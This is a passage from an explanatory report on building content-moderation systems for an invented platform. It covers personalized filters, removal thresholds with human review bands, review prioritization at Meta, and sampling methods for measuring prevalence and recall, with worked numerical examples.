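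Labelling was easiest for people who could recognize unwanted comments but couldn't explain what the comments had in common. They also found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other tools. Those who already knew what they wanted found it tedious and couldn't always find a relevant comment to label. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but saw none. Another worried that the classifier might learn to remove anything about Texas if the unwanted comments happened to mention it.

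Rules worked best for a particular topic or event. Someone upset by a bombing, for example, could block the city's name and a few related words. With rules, users can also see exactly why a comment disappeared. But rules handle relationships between words badly. One participant combined a list of attacks with a list of organizations to catch attacks on organizations, but found that the combination didn't capture how the two were related.

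Prompts were easiest for general preferences that people could put into words, such as hiding hate speech. Participants also looked at the fewest comments with the prompt tool, an average of 53, compared with 133 for labelling and 127 for rules. This matters to people who are building a filter to avoid reading abuse.

### Combining descriptions, labels and corrections

Participants had already started to mix the methods by putting examples and word lists into their prompts. Promptimizer, which Wang, Yurechko and Zhang presented in October 2025, turns this into a procedure:

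1. The user describes what the filter should catch.
2. The model classifies comments five times each, and the user labels 20, mainly ones on which its answers were inconsistent.
3. The program uses these labels to improve the description and adds separate rules for what to catch and what to leave alone.
4. When the user later notices mistakes, they can explain what is wrong with one of them or choose a pattern that several share.
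5. The model suggests changes to individual rules, and the user picks one after seeing how many known mistakes it would fix and how many it would introduce.

The researchers tested this on 16 students, who built filters for either political hate speech or comments about cultural food experiences. Three rounds of user-led changes raised the average F1 from 0.710 to 0.756. A fully automatic method, which rewrote the prompt to fit the original 20 labels, reached 0.749. User control had no clear effect on measured performance, but all 16 participants preferred it. They liked choosing which mistakes to fix, although they found the work fairly demanding.

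The F1 scores don't fit the paper's precision and recall figures. F1 can't exceed the average of the two, which was 0.61 before the changes and 0.66 after. The researchers may have used a different version of F1. Accuracy rose from 57% to 64%, so even the improved filters got 36% of the test comments wrong.

Wang and colleagues then gave a tool based on this method to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. The creators spent about three hours each on it and made 41 filters in total, 23 for moderation and 18 for finding comments they wanted to read. One creator, whose channel covers natural disasters, made a filter for people who push political agendas or conspiracy theories, a problem that YouTube's general settings didn't address. Labelling also helped creators work out what they wanted. The same creator thought they had a clear idea at first, but realized while labelling that they didn't.

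Six of the ten creators were interested in using the tool after the study. Most of the others had too few comments to need it. The trial measured the creators' impressions of their filters, not the filters' accuracy. The tool used the 2023 version of GPT-4. Its only input was the comments, so it couldn't determine whether a comment was relevant to the video. When two viewers insulted each other, one creator's filter for personal attacks couldn't distinguish those insults from attacks on her.

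The model cost $20 to $30 per creator per week. At $20 each, filters for 100,000 users would cost the invented platform $2 million a week. Two cheaper options are to train a small classifier to imitate the model and to let many users share one filter.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

A user who struggles to write a description may still be able to answer questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 asked people about their preferences for five minutes and then predicted their decisions. The researchers tried three kinds of question: invented examples to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open-ended ones. Other participants labelled existing examples or wrote a description, also for up to five minutes. In total, 388 people took part in one of three tasks:

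| Task | What the model predicted | How open-ended questions did |
|---|---|---|
| Online articles | Which of 16 articles a person would want to read | Better than labelling and written descriptions |
| Moral judgements | In which of 28 situations a person would accept stealing bread | About the same as written descriptions |
| Email addresses | Which of 54 addresses a person would consider valid | Better than written descriptions |

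The score was the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. A model that predicted an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The main comparison also rewarded methods that improved quickly. After the full five minutes, the questions still generally led to higher scores, but the differences were not always significant. Much of the benefit was therefore speed, which is valuable when users have little patience.

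Open questions can do better than labels because each answer covers many cases. If someone says they read about science but never about finance, that answer applies to hundreds of articles, while a label on one finance article could reflect its topic, its length or its source. Questions also remind people of cases they forget when they write a description. In the first version of the paper (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

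None of the three tasks was moderation. The moral task was probably the closest, but questions did no better there than written descriptions. The researchers compared questions with labelling only for articles. A newer model, GPT-4o, did not improve every result. When it made the predictions from the same conversations, open-ended questions still did better for articles but did worse for email addresses, because the model relied too heavily on careless answers.

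The model asking the questions can also get stuck on one topic. After one user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral, an open-weight model, kept returning to it for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for emergencies. A model learning moderation preferences could similarly ask ten questions about swearing and none about threats. A platform could avoid this by giving the model a list of topics to cover, such as insults aimed at politicians, swearing between friends, and jokes about religion. The model could then write a description of the user's preferences from the answers and check it by showing the user 20 posts.

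### Borrowing from people with similar views

Another way to stretch a few judgements is to find people who gave similar answers and assume that the user will agree with them about other posts. This is called collaborative filtering, and Gordon and colleagues' jury model works in a similar way. Suppose five people rate posts from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and Ana hasn't seen the sexual joke:

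| | Insult | Swearing | Religious joke | Sexual joke | Total difference from Ana | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 4 | ? | – | – |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Carla | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Eva | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Dev | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.09 |

The weight here is 1 ÷ (1 + total difference), so people who agree with Ana count for more. The prediction is the weighted average of the other ratings:

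(0.50 × 3 + 0.33 × 4 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.09 × 0) ÷ (0.50 + 0.33 + 0.10 + 0.09) = 2.9

The plain average is 2.0. Ana's three answers have moved the prediction most of the way towards Ben and Carla, who share her tastes.

Real tables of ratings are almost empty. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, the ratings would fill only about 0.03% of the table. Two people have rarely rated the same comment. Programs therefore usually describe each person and each post with a short list of numbers, and predict a rating from how well the two lists match. With two numbers each, the formula could be

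predicted rating = m + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where m is the average rating, the u's describe the person and the v's describe the post. Suppose the first pair of numbers represents contempt for a group and the second represents coarse language. If m is 2, Ana's numbers are 1 and −1, and a post's numbers are 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted rating is 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3. The program learns the v's from everybody's ratings and from the text of the posts, so Ana's answers only have to determine her own two numbers. Twenty answers can be enough for that, but not for training a classifier from nothing.

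IndieLabel, a tool presented in *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), uses this approach to let ordinary people check the Perspective classifier for bias. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The comments range from harmless to toxic, with extra ones near the dividing line. The program takes about 30 seconds to train a model of the user's views, then predicts how the user would rate thousands of other posts and shows where Perspective's ratings differ.

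Seventeen people without technical training tested the tool. They found problems that experts had already reported, as well as less familiar ones, such as veiled hatred that Perspective missed and reclaimed slurs that it flagged too often. They also disagreed with each other. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others objected to any use.

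These results show that the predictions were good enough to help people find real problems. An audit can still be useful when many predictions are wrong, because the user looks at the examples before reporting anything. A filter hides posts without the user checking them first, so it needs to be more accurate. The best evidence of accuracy comes from the jury model, whose average error on individual ratings was about a third smaller than that of an ordinary classifier. Kumar and colleagues report that tuning classifiers such as Perspective to individuals improved accuracy by 86% on average, but this is a relative improvement and doesn't show how many errors remained.

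### Users unlike anyone else

Collaborative filtering works badly for people whose views are rare in the data. Suppose Fay joins the five people above and rates the insult, the swearing and the religious joke 4 each. Her ratings differ from Ben's by a total of 4, from Carla's and Dev's by 7 each, and from Eva's by 8, so no one is a close match and all the weights are small. The predicted rating for the sexual joke is 2.2, close to the plain average of 2.0, although Fay would probably give it a 4.

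A program can correct for Fay's general strictness by comparing each rating with the rater's average, but this doesn't work for an unusual concern. If Fay uses a wheelchair and is the only person in the data who minds a certain kind of joke about disability, the program can't learn from other people's ratings which jokes she would want to hide. If the 20 comments don't include such a joke either, the program has no sign that anything is missing.

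Average accuracy can hide this problem, because a filter can work well for 95% of users and fail the rest. The users it fails may be those who most need a personal filter, since the platform's general classifier probably doesn't suit them either. The platform should measure errors separately for users who have no close match. It could also ask these users to describe their preferences in writing, which doesn't depend on anyone else having the same concern.

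Borrowing also requires people to share their ratings. Li and colleagues warn that a small amount of information about someone can sometimes reveal much broader personal characteristics. Twenty judgements about religious and sexual jokes might be enough. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, train a model only on one user's assessments and share neither the data nor the model. This protects the user's privacy, but the user has to supply all the labels.

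### Learning from a community's past removals

A community often has far more data than a single user, because its moderators have already made thousands of decisions. A forum whose moderators remove 100 comments a week has 5,200 examples after a year, at no extra cost. That is slightly more than the invented platform's whole budget. The forum can train a classifier to distinguish removed comments from those that stayed up.

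A new forum has no such history, but it can use the history of other forums. Crossmod, which Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2019 to assist Reddit's moderators, was an early system that learned across communities. A new forum could, for example, take the 100 classifiers from the study of Reddit's shared norms and flag any comment that most of them mark for removal.

This should work for norms that most communities share, but not where communities want opposite things. The forum could instead look for similar communities, just as Ana's filter looked for similar people. Its moderators might judge 20 comments and keep the classifiers that agree with them most. With only 20 comments, about two in 100 classifiers that guess at random would get at least 15 right, so the moderators should check the chosen ones on new comments before relying on them.

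### What removal logs leave out

Removal logs record what moderators removed, not everything they would have wanted to remove. A comment may have stayed up because a moderator approved it or because no moderator saw it.

Suppose a forum gets 10,000 comments a week, of which 200 are violations. The moderators remove 60 and never see the other 140. If the forum treats every remaining comment as acceptable, only 1.4% of its "keep" labels are wrong, but 70% of the violations are mislabeled. If the moderators missed violations at random, a classifier that learned these labels perfectly would give a typical violation a 30% probability of removal, so it would remove nothing at a threshold of 50%.

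Moderators probably don't miss violations at random. If they did, a lower threshold would solve this problem. But they may rarely look at old threads, work mostly in the daytime, or depend on reports from members who tolerate certain kinds of abuse. The classifier would then learn to treat the violations they miss as acceptable. Testing it on the same log would hide the problem, and would even count a correct detection as a mistake if the moderators had missed that violation.

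Removals can also be misleading training data. Reddit's AutoMod, the site's most widely used moderation tool, removes posts that match patterns written by moderators, and a classifier trained on these removals may only relearn those patterns. Moderators may also remove a harmless reply along with the argument around it, or apply a rule that the forum later drops. Even a complete log would reflect the moderators' preferences, which may differ from the members'.

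A few new judgements can correct much of this. The forum could ask its moderators to judge 100 comments that the classifier flags but that are still up, 100 random comments from neglected threads, and 100 previously removed comments with the original decision hidden. At 30 seconds each, this would take two and a half hours. The forum should also start recording when a moderator reads a comment and decides to keep it, because those decisions are much better evidence of what is acceptable than comments that nobody checked.

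Community filters may also need to be easier to explain than personal ones. Wang and colleagues point out that moderators have to answer for their decisions, and may therefore prefer visible rules even if a language model catches more.

### Who should do the work

The main argument for personal filters is that people disagree about which posts they want to see, and one person's filter doesn't change anyone else's feed. If Ana hides jokes about religion, Dev can still read them. The platform doesn't have to choose one standard for both, and people with unusual needs don't have to persuade a majority.

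The main objection to personalized moderation is that it makes users do work that the platform used to do. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes reactions to an Intel tool with sliders for different categories of offensive speech. One critic asked, "Why would the onus be on the user to do the filtering?" The burden is greatest for people who receive the most abuse, because they have the most to filter and have to read some of it to build and correct the filter.

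Personal filters also can't prevent harm that happens out of the user's sight. If someone publishes Ana's address, hiding the post from her doesn't stop others from turning up at her house. False accusations and organized harassment raise the same problem. A platform still needs common rules for posts that harm people who don't see them, and personal filters are better suited to posts that mainly harm the reader.

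Sharing filters can reduce the work of making them. Three of the filters that YouTube creators made in the Promptimizer trial were for spam and three were for hate speech, so different people were building much the same thing. Some creators suggested starting from templates or from other creators' filters. The invented platform could offer a dozen ready-made filters with readable descriptions and let users change individual rules. A user who wanted to hide insults but keep friendly teasing might then need to correct only a few posts, and one who never opened the settings would still have the platform's ordinary protection.

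## Setting the removal threshold and choosing what people still review

A classifier estimates the probability that each post breaks the invented platform's rules, but the platform still has to decide what to do. A 30% chance might justify removing a suspected death threat but not a suspected off-topic joke. The right decision depends on how bad each kind of error is and on whether a person is free to check the post.

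### A good classifier with bad results

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable posts. On a typical day, it would produce these results:

| | Violations | Acceptable posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

The classifier's precision is 950 ÷ 10,940, or 8.7%. If the platform removed every flagged post, it would take down more than ten acceptable posts for each violation, because the 1% error rate applies to acceptable posts, which outnumber violations 999 to 1. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 acceptable posts.

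Suppose that a missed violation does 5 units of harm and a wrongful removal does 2. Automatically removing all the flagged posts would then do 9,990 × 2 + 50 × 5 = 20,230 units of harm a day. Removing nothing would do 1,000 × 5 = 5,000, about a quarter as much.

The same classifier is useful if people check what it flags. If a review costs 0.2 and reviewers are always right, the daily cost is 10,940 × 0.2 + 50 × 5 = 2,438, about half the cost of doing nothing. But at 30 seconds each, the reviews would take 91 hours a day.

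### Three choices for each post

The platform can reduce the work by reviewing only the posts for which a review has a lower expected loss than either leaving the post up or removing it. If p is the probability of violation, the expected loss is 5p for leaving a post up and 2(1 − p) for removing it. The loss for a review is 0.2 whatever the probability.

| Probability of violation | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest choice |
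|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.96 | 0.20 | Leave up |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Remove |

Leaving a post up has the lowest expected loss when 5p is less than 0.2, so posts with p below 0.04 stay up. Removal has the lowest expected loss when 2(1 − p) is less than 0.2, so posts with p above 0.90 come down. A person reviews posts in between. Without reviewers, the platform would remove every post for which 5p is more than 2(1 − p), which gives a single threshold of 2/7, or about 0.29.

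If a, b and c are the losses from a wrongful removal, a missed violation and a review, the review band runs from c/b to 1 − c/a. The threshold without review is a/(a + b). Doubling all three losses leaves the band and the threshold unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios between the losses. Some posts are worth reviewing as long as c is less than ab/(a + b), which is 1.43 here.

The band narrows when reviewers make mistakes. If they are wrong 10% of the time, the average loss per review rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × (5p + 2(1 − p)), because it includes the losses from their errors.

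| Reviewers | Price of a review | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Always right but busy | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Always right but very busy | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The last two rows show what to do when more posts fall in the band than reviewers can handle. The platform can calculate the band using a review cost higher than the real one, raising it until the number of posts in the band matches the reviewers' capacity. The posts that drop out of the band are those where a review would have helped least.

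Some of the posts that drop out could get a milder penalty. Suppose that showing a post to fewer people carries a loss of 2 if it is a violation and 0.5 if it is acceptable. With no reviewers available, this would be the choice with the lowest expected loss for posts whose probability of being a violation is between 0.14 and 0.43. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) goes further and adjusts a mix of interventions over time, depending on their effects. In simulations of two scenarios, this approach had the lowest overall losses of the strategies compared and helped the simulated platform recover from a sudden shock.

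### When the score isn't a true probability

These thresholds work only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of posts with a score of 0.3 are violations, for example. A classifier trained on the platform's seed set would be far from calibrated, because a quarter of the posts in that set were violations, compared with 0.1% of all posts.

A standard correction multiplies the odds of violation by the true odds (1 to 999) divided by the odds in the training data (1 to 3), or about 0.003. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 0.027 to 1, a probability of 2.6%. If the platform used the raw score, it would remove this post, which should stay up under the rule. A raw score of 0.93 corresponds to the lower limit of 0.04, and a raw score of 0.9997 to the upper limit of 0.90.

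The correction assumes that the violations in the seed set are typical of those on the platform. Keyword searches and user reports don't guarantee this, so the platform should check the corrected probabilities against new labels.

Language models need calibration too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested several corrections on models that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs. One correction has the model classify a blank input to show whether it favours a particular answer. This worked best for users' requests. Making all the probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor worked better for chatbots' responses.

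Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, simpler model to estimate whether a language model's verdict is right. The second model uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the confidence that the language model reports, and two special answers, one for unclear evidence and one for unclear policy. A platform can send posts with unclear evidence to senior reviewers and use those where the policy is unclear to improve it. On two moderation datasets, the method gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty. Having the language model reason before answering made it overconfident.

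The costs in this work are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of an error, based partly on the customers a company would lose through errors. If both kinds of error cost the same, the rule above would never send an item to review at that cost, because even guessing at random costs only half an error on average. Their formula makes reviews look more valuable by counting errors twice, as a cost when the system accepts a wrong verdict and as a saving when a reviewer catches one. They report that other costs didn't change the ranking of the methods, so their comparison of methods is more useful than their threshold.

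### Finding a cost ratio that nobody can state

The weights of 5 and 2 were made up. A real platform has to get them from the people responsible for its policy, and few people can say how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed threat. Metric elicitation avoids this question by having the policymakers choose between classifiers.

Suppose the platform's head of policy considers several offers to catch 100 more violations a day by removing more acceptable posts:

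| Extra acceptable posts removed | Accept? | Wrongful removals as bad as one missed violation |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | No | Fewer than 4 |
| 200 | Yes | 2 to 4 |
| 300 | No | 2 to 3 |
| 250 | Can't decide | About 2.5 |

A ratio of 2.5 gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 2.5), the same 2/7 as before.

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a search over classifiers that a platform could use. Each cost ratio has its own best threshold, so a person's preferred threshold reveals their ratio. In one version, the search starts with thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the person compares the results at each threshold with those at the next. Someone who prefers the results at 0.25 to those at both 0 and 0.5 must have an ideal threshold between 0 and 0.5, so the next round divides that range. Each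 round of four comparisons halves the range, so 20 comparisons narrow it to about 0.03.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried this version on ten people, using cancer diagnosis as the task. Everyone knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. Their choices implied that it was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad. The ratio inferred for each person correctly predicted 73–100% of their answers to 15 further comparisons, averaging 91%.

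The study is encouraging but small, and it didn't test whether people's own rough guesses at the ratio would have predicted their choices equally well. The threshold also depends heavily on who is asked. With the same classifier, one participant's ratio would mean acting at a probability of 3%, and another's at 36%.

Small test sets also limit the method, because nearby thresholds may produce exactly the same errors. In simulations by Hiranandani and colleagues with 569 medical cases, the search failed to recover the true weights in 79% of tests under a strict tolerance and in 7% under a looser tolerance. With 19,020 cases from another dataset, the failure rates were 57% and 0%.

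A platform would need to adapt the questions because violations are rare. Ali and colleagues showed errors per 100 patients, but 100 posts on the invented platform contain only 0.1 violations on average, so daily totals would be clearer. The platform should also ask about threats, nudity and spam separately, since missing a threat is probably much worse than missing spam.

### Reviewing until most violations are found

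Some platforms may prefer to set a target for recall, such as finding 80% of violations. Lawyers do this when they search a company's files for nearly everything relevant to a lawsuit. In technology-assisted review, they label some documents, train a classifier on them, and read the documents most likely to be relevant first.

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, applied the lawyers' cost model to moderation. The total cost is the number of posts people label for training, plus the smallest number of top-ranked posts they would then have to review to reach the target. The researchers tested it on 115,737 Wikipedia comments, using four definitions of a personal attack and a recall target of 80%. These are the average results when uncertainty sampling chose the training comments:

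| Training labels | Further reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,002 | 38,878 | 39,880 |
| 2,002 | 27,385 | 29,387 |
| 4,002 | 20,200 | 24,202 |
| 8,002 | 13,142 | 21,144 |

With 8,002 randomly chosen training labels, people had to read 47,106 comments in total, instead of the 92,590 they would have had to read without a classifier. On posts from the social network ASKfm, uncertainty sampling saved 28% compared with random training labels, about half the saving on Wikipedia.

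The model also shows when to stop training. Going from 1,002 to 2,002 labels saved about 11,500 later reviews, but the last 1,000 labels saved only about 1,160. For some rare categories, further labels eventually took more work than they saved.

Lawyers usually search a fixed collection, while a platform gets new posts every day. Suppose 1,000 more training labels would reduce the invented platform's daily reviews from 10,000 to 9,800. In a single search, the labels would take 800 more judgements than they saved. On the platform, the reviews saved would equal the added labels after five days, provided the posts and rules didn't change much in that time.

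The experiment was simpler than real moderation. Every review cost the same, and the researchers knew the exact recall because all the comments already had labels. A platform would have to estimate recall, which takes more judgements.

A recall target can also require reviews that cost more than the harm they prevent, by the platform's own estimates. If only one in 200 of the remaining top-ranked posts is a violation, 200 reviews cost 40 in total and prevent a harm of 5. The earlier rule would stop review once it took more than 25 reviews to find a violation.

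### How Meta decides what to review first

When there are too many posts to review, the order in which people review them matters. At the end of 2021, about 15,000 people reviewed more than 2 million items a day for Meta. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company chose those items.

Meta had many risk models, each looking for a particular kind of violation. Some were classifiers and others were simple rules written by hand. Their scores weren't comparable, since a 0.8 might usually indicate a serious violation when it came from one model and a false alarm when it came from another. A program therefore rescaled each model's scores using reviewers' recent findings, then used each item's highest rescaled score as its predicted severity.

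The item's value for review also depended on its audience:

value = (predicted future views + a constant) × severity.

Suppose the constant is 1,000. A mild violation with a severity of 0.4 and 10,000 expected views gets a value of 4,400. A serious one with a severity of 5 and 50 expected views gets 5,250, so it is reviewed first. Without the constant, the serious violation would get 250 and might wait for days. Meta also prioritized items whose value was changing fastest, such as a post starting to go viral.

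Meta learned an item's true severity only if someone reviewed it. A new risk model might therefore look useless just because people had reviewed few of its suggestions. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, because a gambler learns only about the machines they play.

Meta's solution was to add a bonus for uncertainty to each model's estimated value. Suppose an established model has an estimate of 0.60 and a bonus of 0.05, while a new one has an estimate of 0.40 and a bonus of 0.30. Reviewers see the new model's items first because its total is 0.70, against 0.65 for the established model. If they find those items harmless, the new model's estimate falls. Its bonus also shrinks as labels accumulate, and in the basic formula, four times as much evidence halves it.

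The program updated its estimates every five minutes and gave older labels less weight, which helped with sudden trends. For example, after the final of the European football championship, users posted racist comments about Black players, using emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Meta quickly added a rule for those emojis in discussions of football, and the program could learn from reviews how reliable the rule was.

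In a test with more than 2 million reviews in August 2021, the method raised the total value of reviewed items by 13% compared with Meta's previous system. According to Avadhanula and colleagues, the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of reviewers' time a year to achieve the same result. That is roughly 390 full-time jobs. But the 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 0.9–25.2%, so the real gain could have been close to zero. The method was also designed to increase this measure, which depends on Meta's own severity ratings.

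### Letting the queue set the threshold

A fixed review band doesn't adapt when posts arrive faster or reviewers go home. If 1,200 posts a day fall in the band and reviewers can judge only 1,000, then after ten days 2,000 posts are waiting, and each new one waits about two days. By then, many people have seen the posts that break the rules.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) choose which posts get a review based on the length of the queue. Their program immediately keeps or removes each new post, decides whether to also send it to reviewers, and chooses which waiting post the reviewers see next.

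The program sends a post to reviewers if the loss a review could prevent is at least as large as the estimated loss from making other posts wait. Suppose an automatic decision about a post causes an average loss of 0.2 an hour, and people will see the post for 50 hours. A review could then prevent a loss of up to 10. If the program counts a loss of 1 for each post of the same type already waiting, it sends the new post to reviewers when ten or fewer are waiting. When the queue is longer, a review must be able to prevent a larger loss for the post to be added.

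The program also considers how much posts of the same type differ in harm. Suppose all posts of one type are slightly harmful. They look borderline, but reviewers would always reach the same verdict, so checking them is pointless. Posts of another type might be harmless on average but include a few serious threats that only a person can recognize. Thresholds based on average harm would send reviewers the first type instead of the second.

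Lykouris and Weng simulated a platform whose review capacity repeatedly fell from nine reviewers to two and recovered. Their method's losses stayed close to those of an idealized plan with the same capacity. Five methods that ignored the review queue did much worse, including one that was given the expected number of posts and reviewers in each period. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right, which probably makes reviews look more valuable than they are.

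*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also recommends shifting the threshold as the review queue grows or the classifier becomes less reliable. But it finds that, past a certain point, no rule can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely. The platform then needs more reviewers, a better classifier or lower standards.

### The posts nobody checks

Reviewers' decisions also become training data, so the review rule determines what the classifier can learn. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma, in which every review adds to the workload but also helps the system improve.

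Suppose users of the invented platform start making threats in new slang, and the classifier gives these posts a 0.01 probability of violation. This is below the lower limit of 0.04, so the posts stay up without review. If there are 200 a day, users will have posted 73,000 after a year, and reviewers will have labelled none of them. However often the platform retrains the classifier on the reviewers' labels, they will contain no evidence that its estimate is too low.

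The same thing can happen to harmless posts. If the classifier gives a common joke a probability of 0.95, the platform removes it every time. Users may appeal, but many won't bother, and those who do may not be typical.

A bonus for uncertainty helps only if the uncertain posts reach a reviewer. Lykouris and Weng simulated two types of post. Half of the posts of the first type were harmful, and each stayed relevant for a long time, so reviewing them seemed especially valuable. Posts of the second type stayed relevant for less time, but 95% were harmful. A method that relied on optimistic estimates always had more posts of the first type to send for review. It sent none of the roughly 38,000 posts of the second type, so it never learned that most of them were harmful.

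Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue with room for one post. When the program can't yet determine whether a type of post is harmful on average, it puts an example there, and reviewers take it next. The limit of one keeps these posts from taking up all the reviewers' time. In the simulation, the program soon learned that the neglected type was harmful. Lykouris and Weng say that Meta's method relies on similar optimism, but their simulation doesn't show that Meta's system failed in this way.

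Even the separate queue wouldn't find the new slang if the program already rated such posts as very likely to be harmless. The platform therefore has to review some posts at random, including ones the program classifies with high confidence. For removed posts, this takes little time. If the platform removes 500 posts a day automatically, checking a random 5% takes about 12 minutes a day and gives 750 labels in a month. The platform can also restore any acceptable posts that reviewers find.

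Random checks of the posts that stay up are much less productive. If 300 violations a day remain among nearly a million posts, 100 random checks a day would find about one violation a month. The platform can improve the odds by giving every post some chance of review, and a higher chance to posts that are unfamiliar, widely viewed or reported by users. It should record each post's chance of selection, because it will need those numbers to use the same labels for measurement.

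## Testing whether the learned preferences are the right ones

Once the hypothetical platform has a classifier and a removal threshold, it needs to know how many violations the system misses and how many acceptable posts it removes. It already has thousands of labelled posts, but most came from keyword searches, user reports and active learning, so they aren't representative of a typical day's posts.

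### Why the chosen posts make a poor test

Suppose the platform sets aside 1,000 of the posts that active learning selected and tests the classifier on them. This is the classifier from the threshold example, which catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts. The test might give a very different impression:

| | Posts chosen by active learning | All posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are violations | 40% | 0.1% |
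| Recall | 70% | 95% |
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 30% | 1% |
| Precision | 61% | 8.7% |

Recall looks lower than it is because the program picked posts that confused the classifier. Precision looks seven times as high as it is because violations are 400 times as common among these posts as on the platform. The test could also overstate recall if the program never picked threats in new slang. The platform can't tell from these results alone whether each figure is too high or too low.

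Reweighting can correct the figures if the platform knows how likely each post was to enter the sample. A post with a one in 1,000 chance of selection, for example, counts as 1,000 posts. But uncertainty sampling gives most posts no chance of selection, and no weighting can make the selected posts represent them. So the platform has to plan its test sample in advance and give every post some chance of selection.

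### The price of a random test

A simple random sample avoids this problem, at a high price. If p is the prevalence and SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, the number of judgements needed is

n = p × (1 − p) ÷ SE².

On the invented platform, p is 0.001. A standard error of one tenth of p requires n = 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0001², or 99,900 judgements. These would take 833 hours, and the estimate would usually fall between 0.08% and 0.12%. If the platform used its whole budget of 5,000 judgements for this estimate, the range would be about 0.01% to 0.19%.

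Precision takes much less reviewing to measure than recall, because the platform only has to sample posts it removed, while recall also depends on violations that nobody has found. If reviewers check 400 removals and confirm 360, precision is about 90%, give or take 3 points. That check takes less than three and a half hours of work.

Sometimes a sample can show only that a violation is rare. If reviewers find no examples in n random views, they can be about 95% confident that the prevalence is below 3 ÷ n. Meta publishes upper limits like this for its rarest violations, and uses a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda as an illustration. By this formula, 7,500 views with no examples would support that limit.

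### Sampling high and low scores separately

The platform can reduce the cost by using its classifier to decide where to look, as long as people still provide the labels. Suppose it wants to estimate prevalence over a month, and the 1% of posts with the highest scores contain 80% of the violations. Then 8% of the high-scoring posts are violations, compared with about 0.02% of the rest. The platform samples the two groups separately and combines the results:

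prevalence = 0.01 × (share of violations in the high-scoring sample) + 0.99 × (share in the low-scoring sample).

If W is a group's share of all posts and p is the share of violations within it, the best number of judgements for each group is proportional to W × √(p × (1 − p)). With that division, the total needed is

n = (sum of W × √(p × (1 − p)) over the groups)² ÷ SE².

The high-scoring group contributes 0.01 × √(0.08 × 0.92) = 0.0027 to the sum, and the low-scoring group contributes 0.0141. The sum is 0.0168, so about 28,200 judgements are needed for the same standard error as before. In practice, the platform would first need a small pilot sample to estimate the shares.

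About 23,600 of the 28,200 judgements go to low-scoring posts, where reviewers would expect to find only five violations. Even if the platform already knew the right answer for every high-scoring post, it would still need about 19,800 judgements for the others. The cost therefore depends mostly on how many violations the classifier hides among posts it considers safe:

| Violations in the top 1% of posts | Judgements needed | Of these, low-scoring posts |
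|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59,600 | 54,300 |
| 80% | 28,200 | 23,600 |
| 95% | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| 99% | 3,800 | 1,900 |

The same few posts determine the estimate of recall. Suppose the platform removes everything in the top 1%. Reviewers find 364 violations among the high-scoring posts, each representing 66 posts, and five among the low-scoring ones, each representing about 1,260. The platform therefore catches an estimated 24,000 violations and misses 6,300, for a recall of 79%. If reviewers had happened to find two low-scoring violations instead of five, the estimate would be 91%, and if they had found eight, it would be 70%.

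A second model that works differently could reduce the number of judgements needed. Suppose a language model reads the low-scoring posts and flags 1% of them, and these contain half of the hidden violations. Sampling the flagged posts as a third group would reduce the total from 28,200 judgements to about 18,500. That is still nearly four times the platform's budget and would take six months at 100 judgements a day.

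### Pinterest's daily measurements

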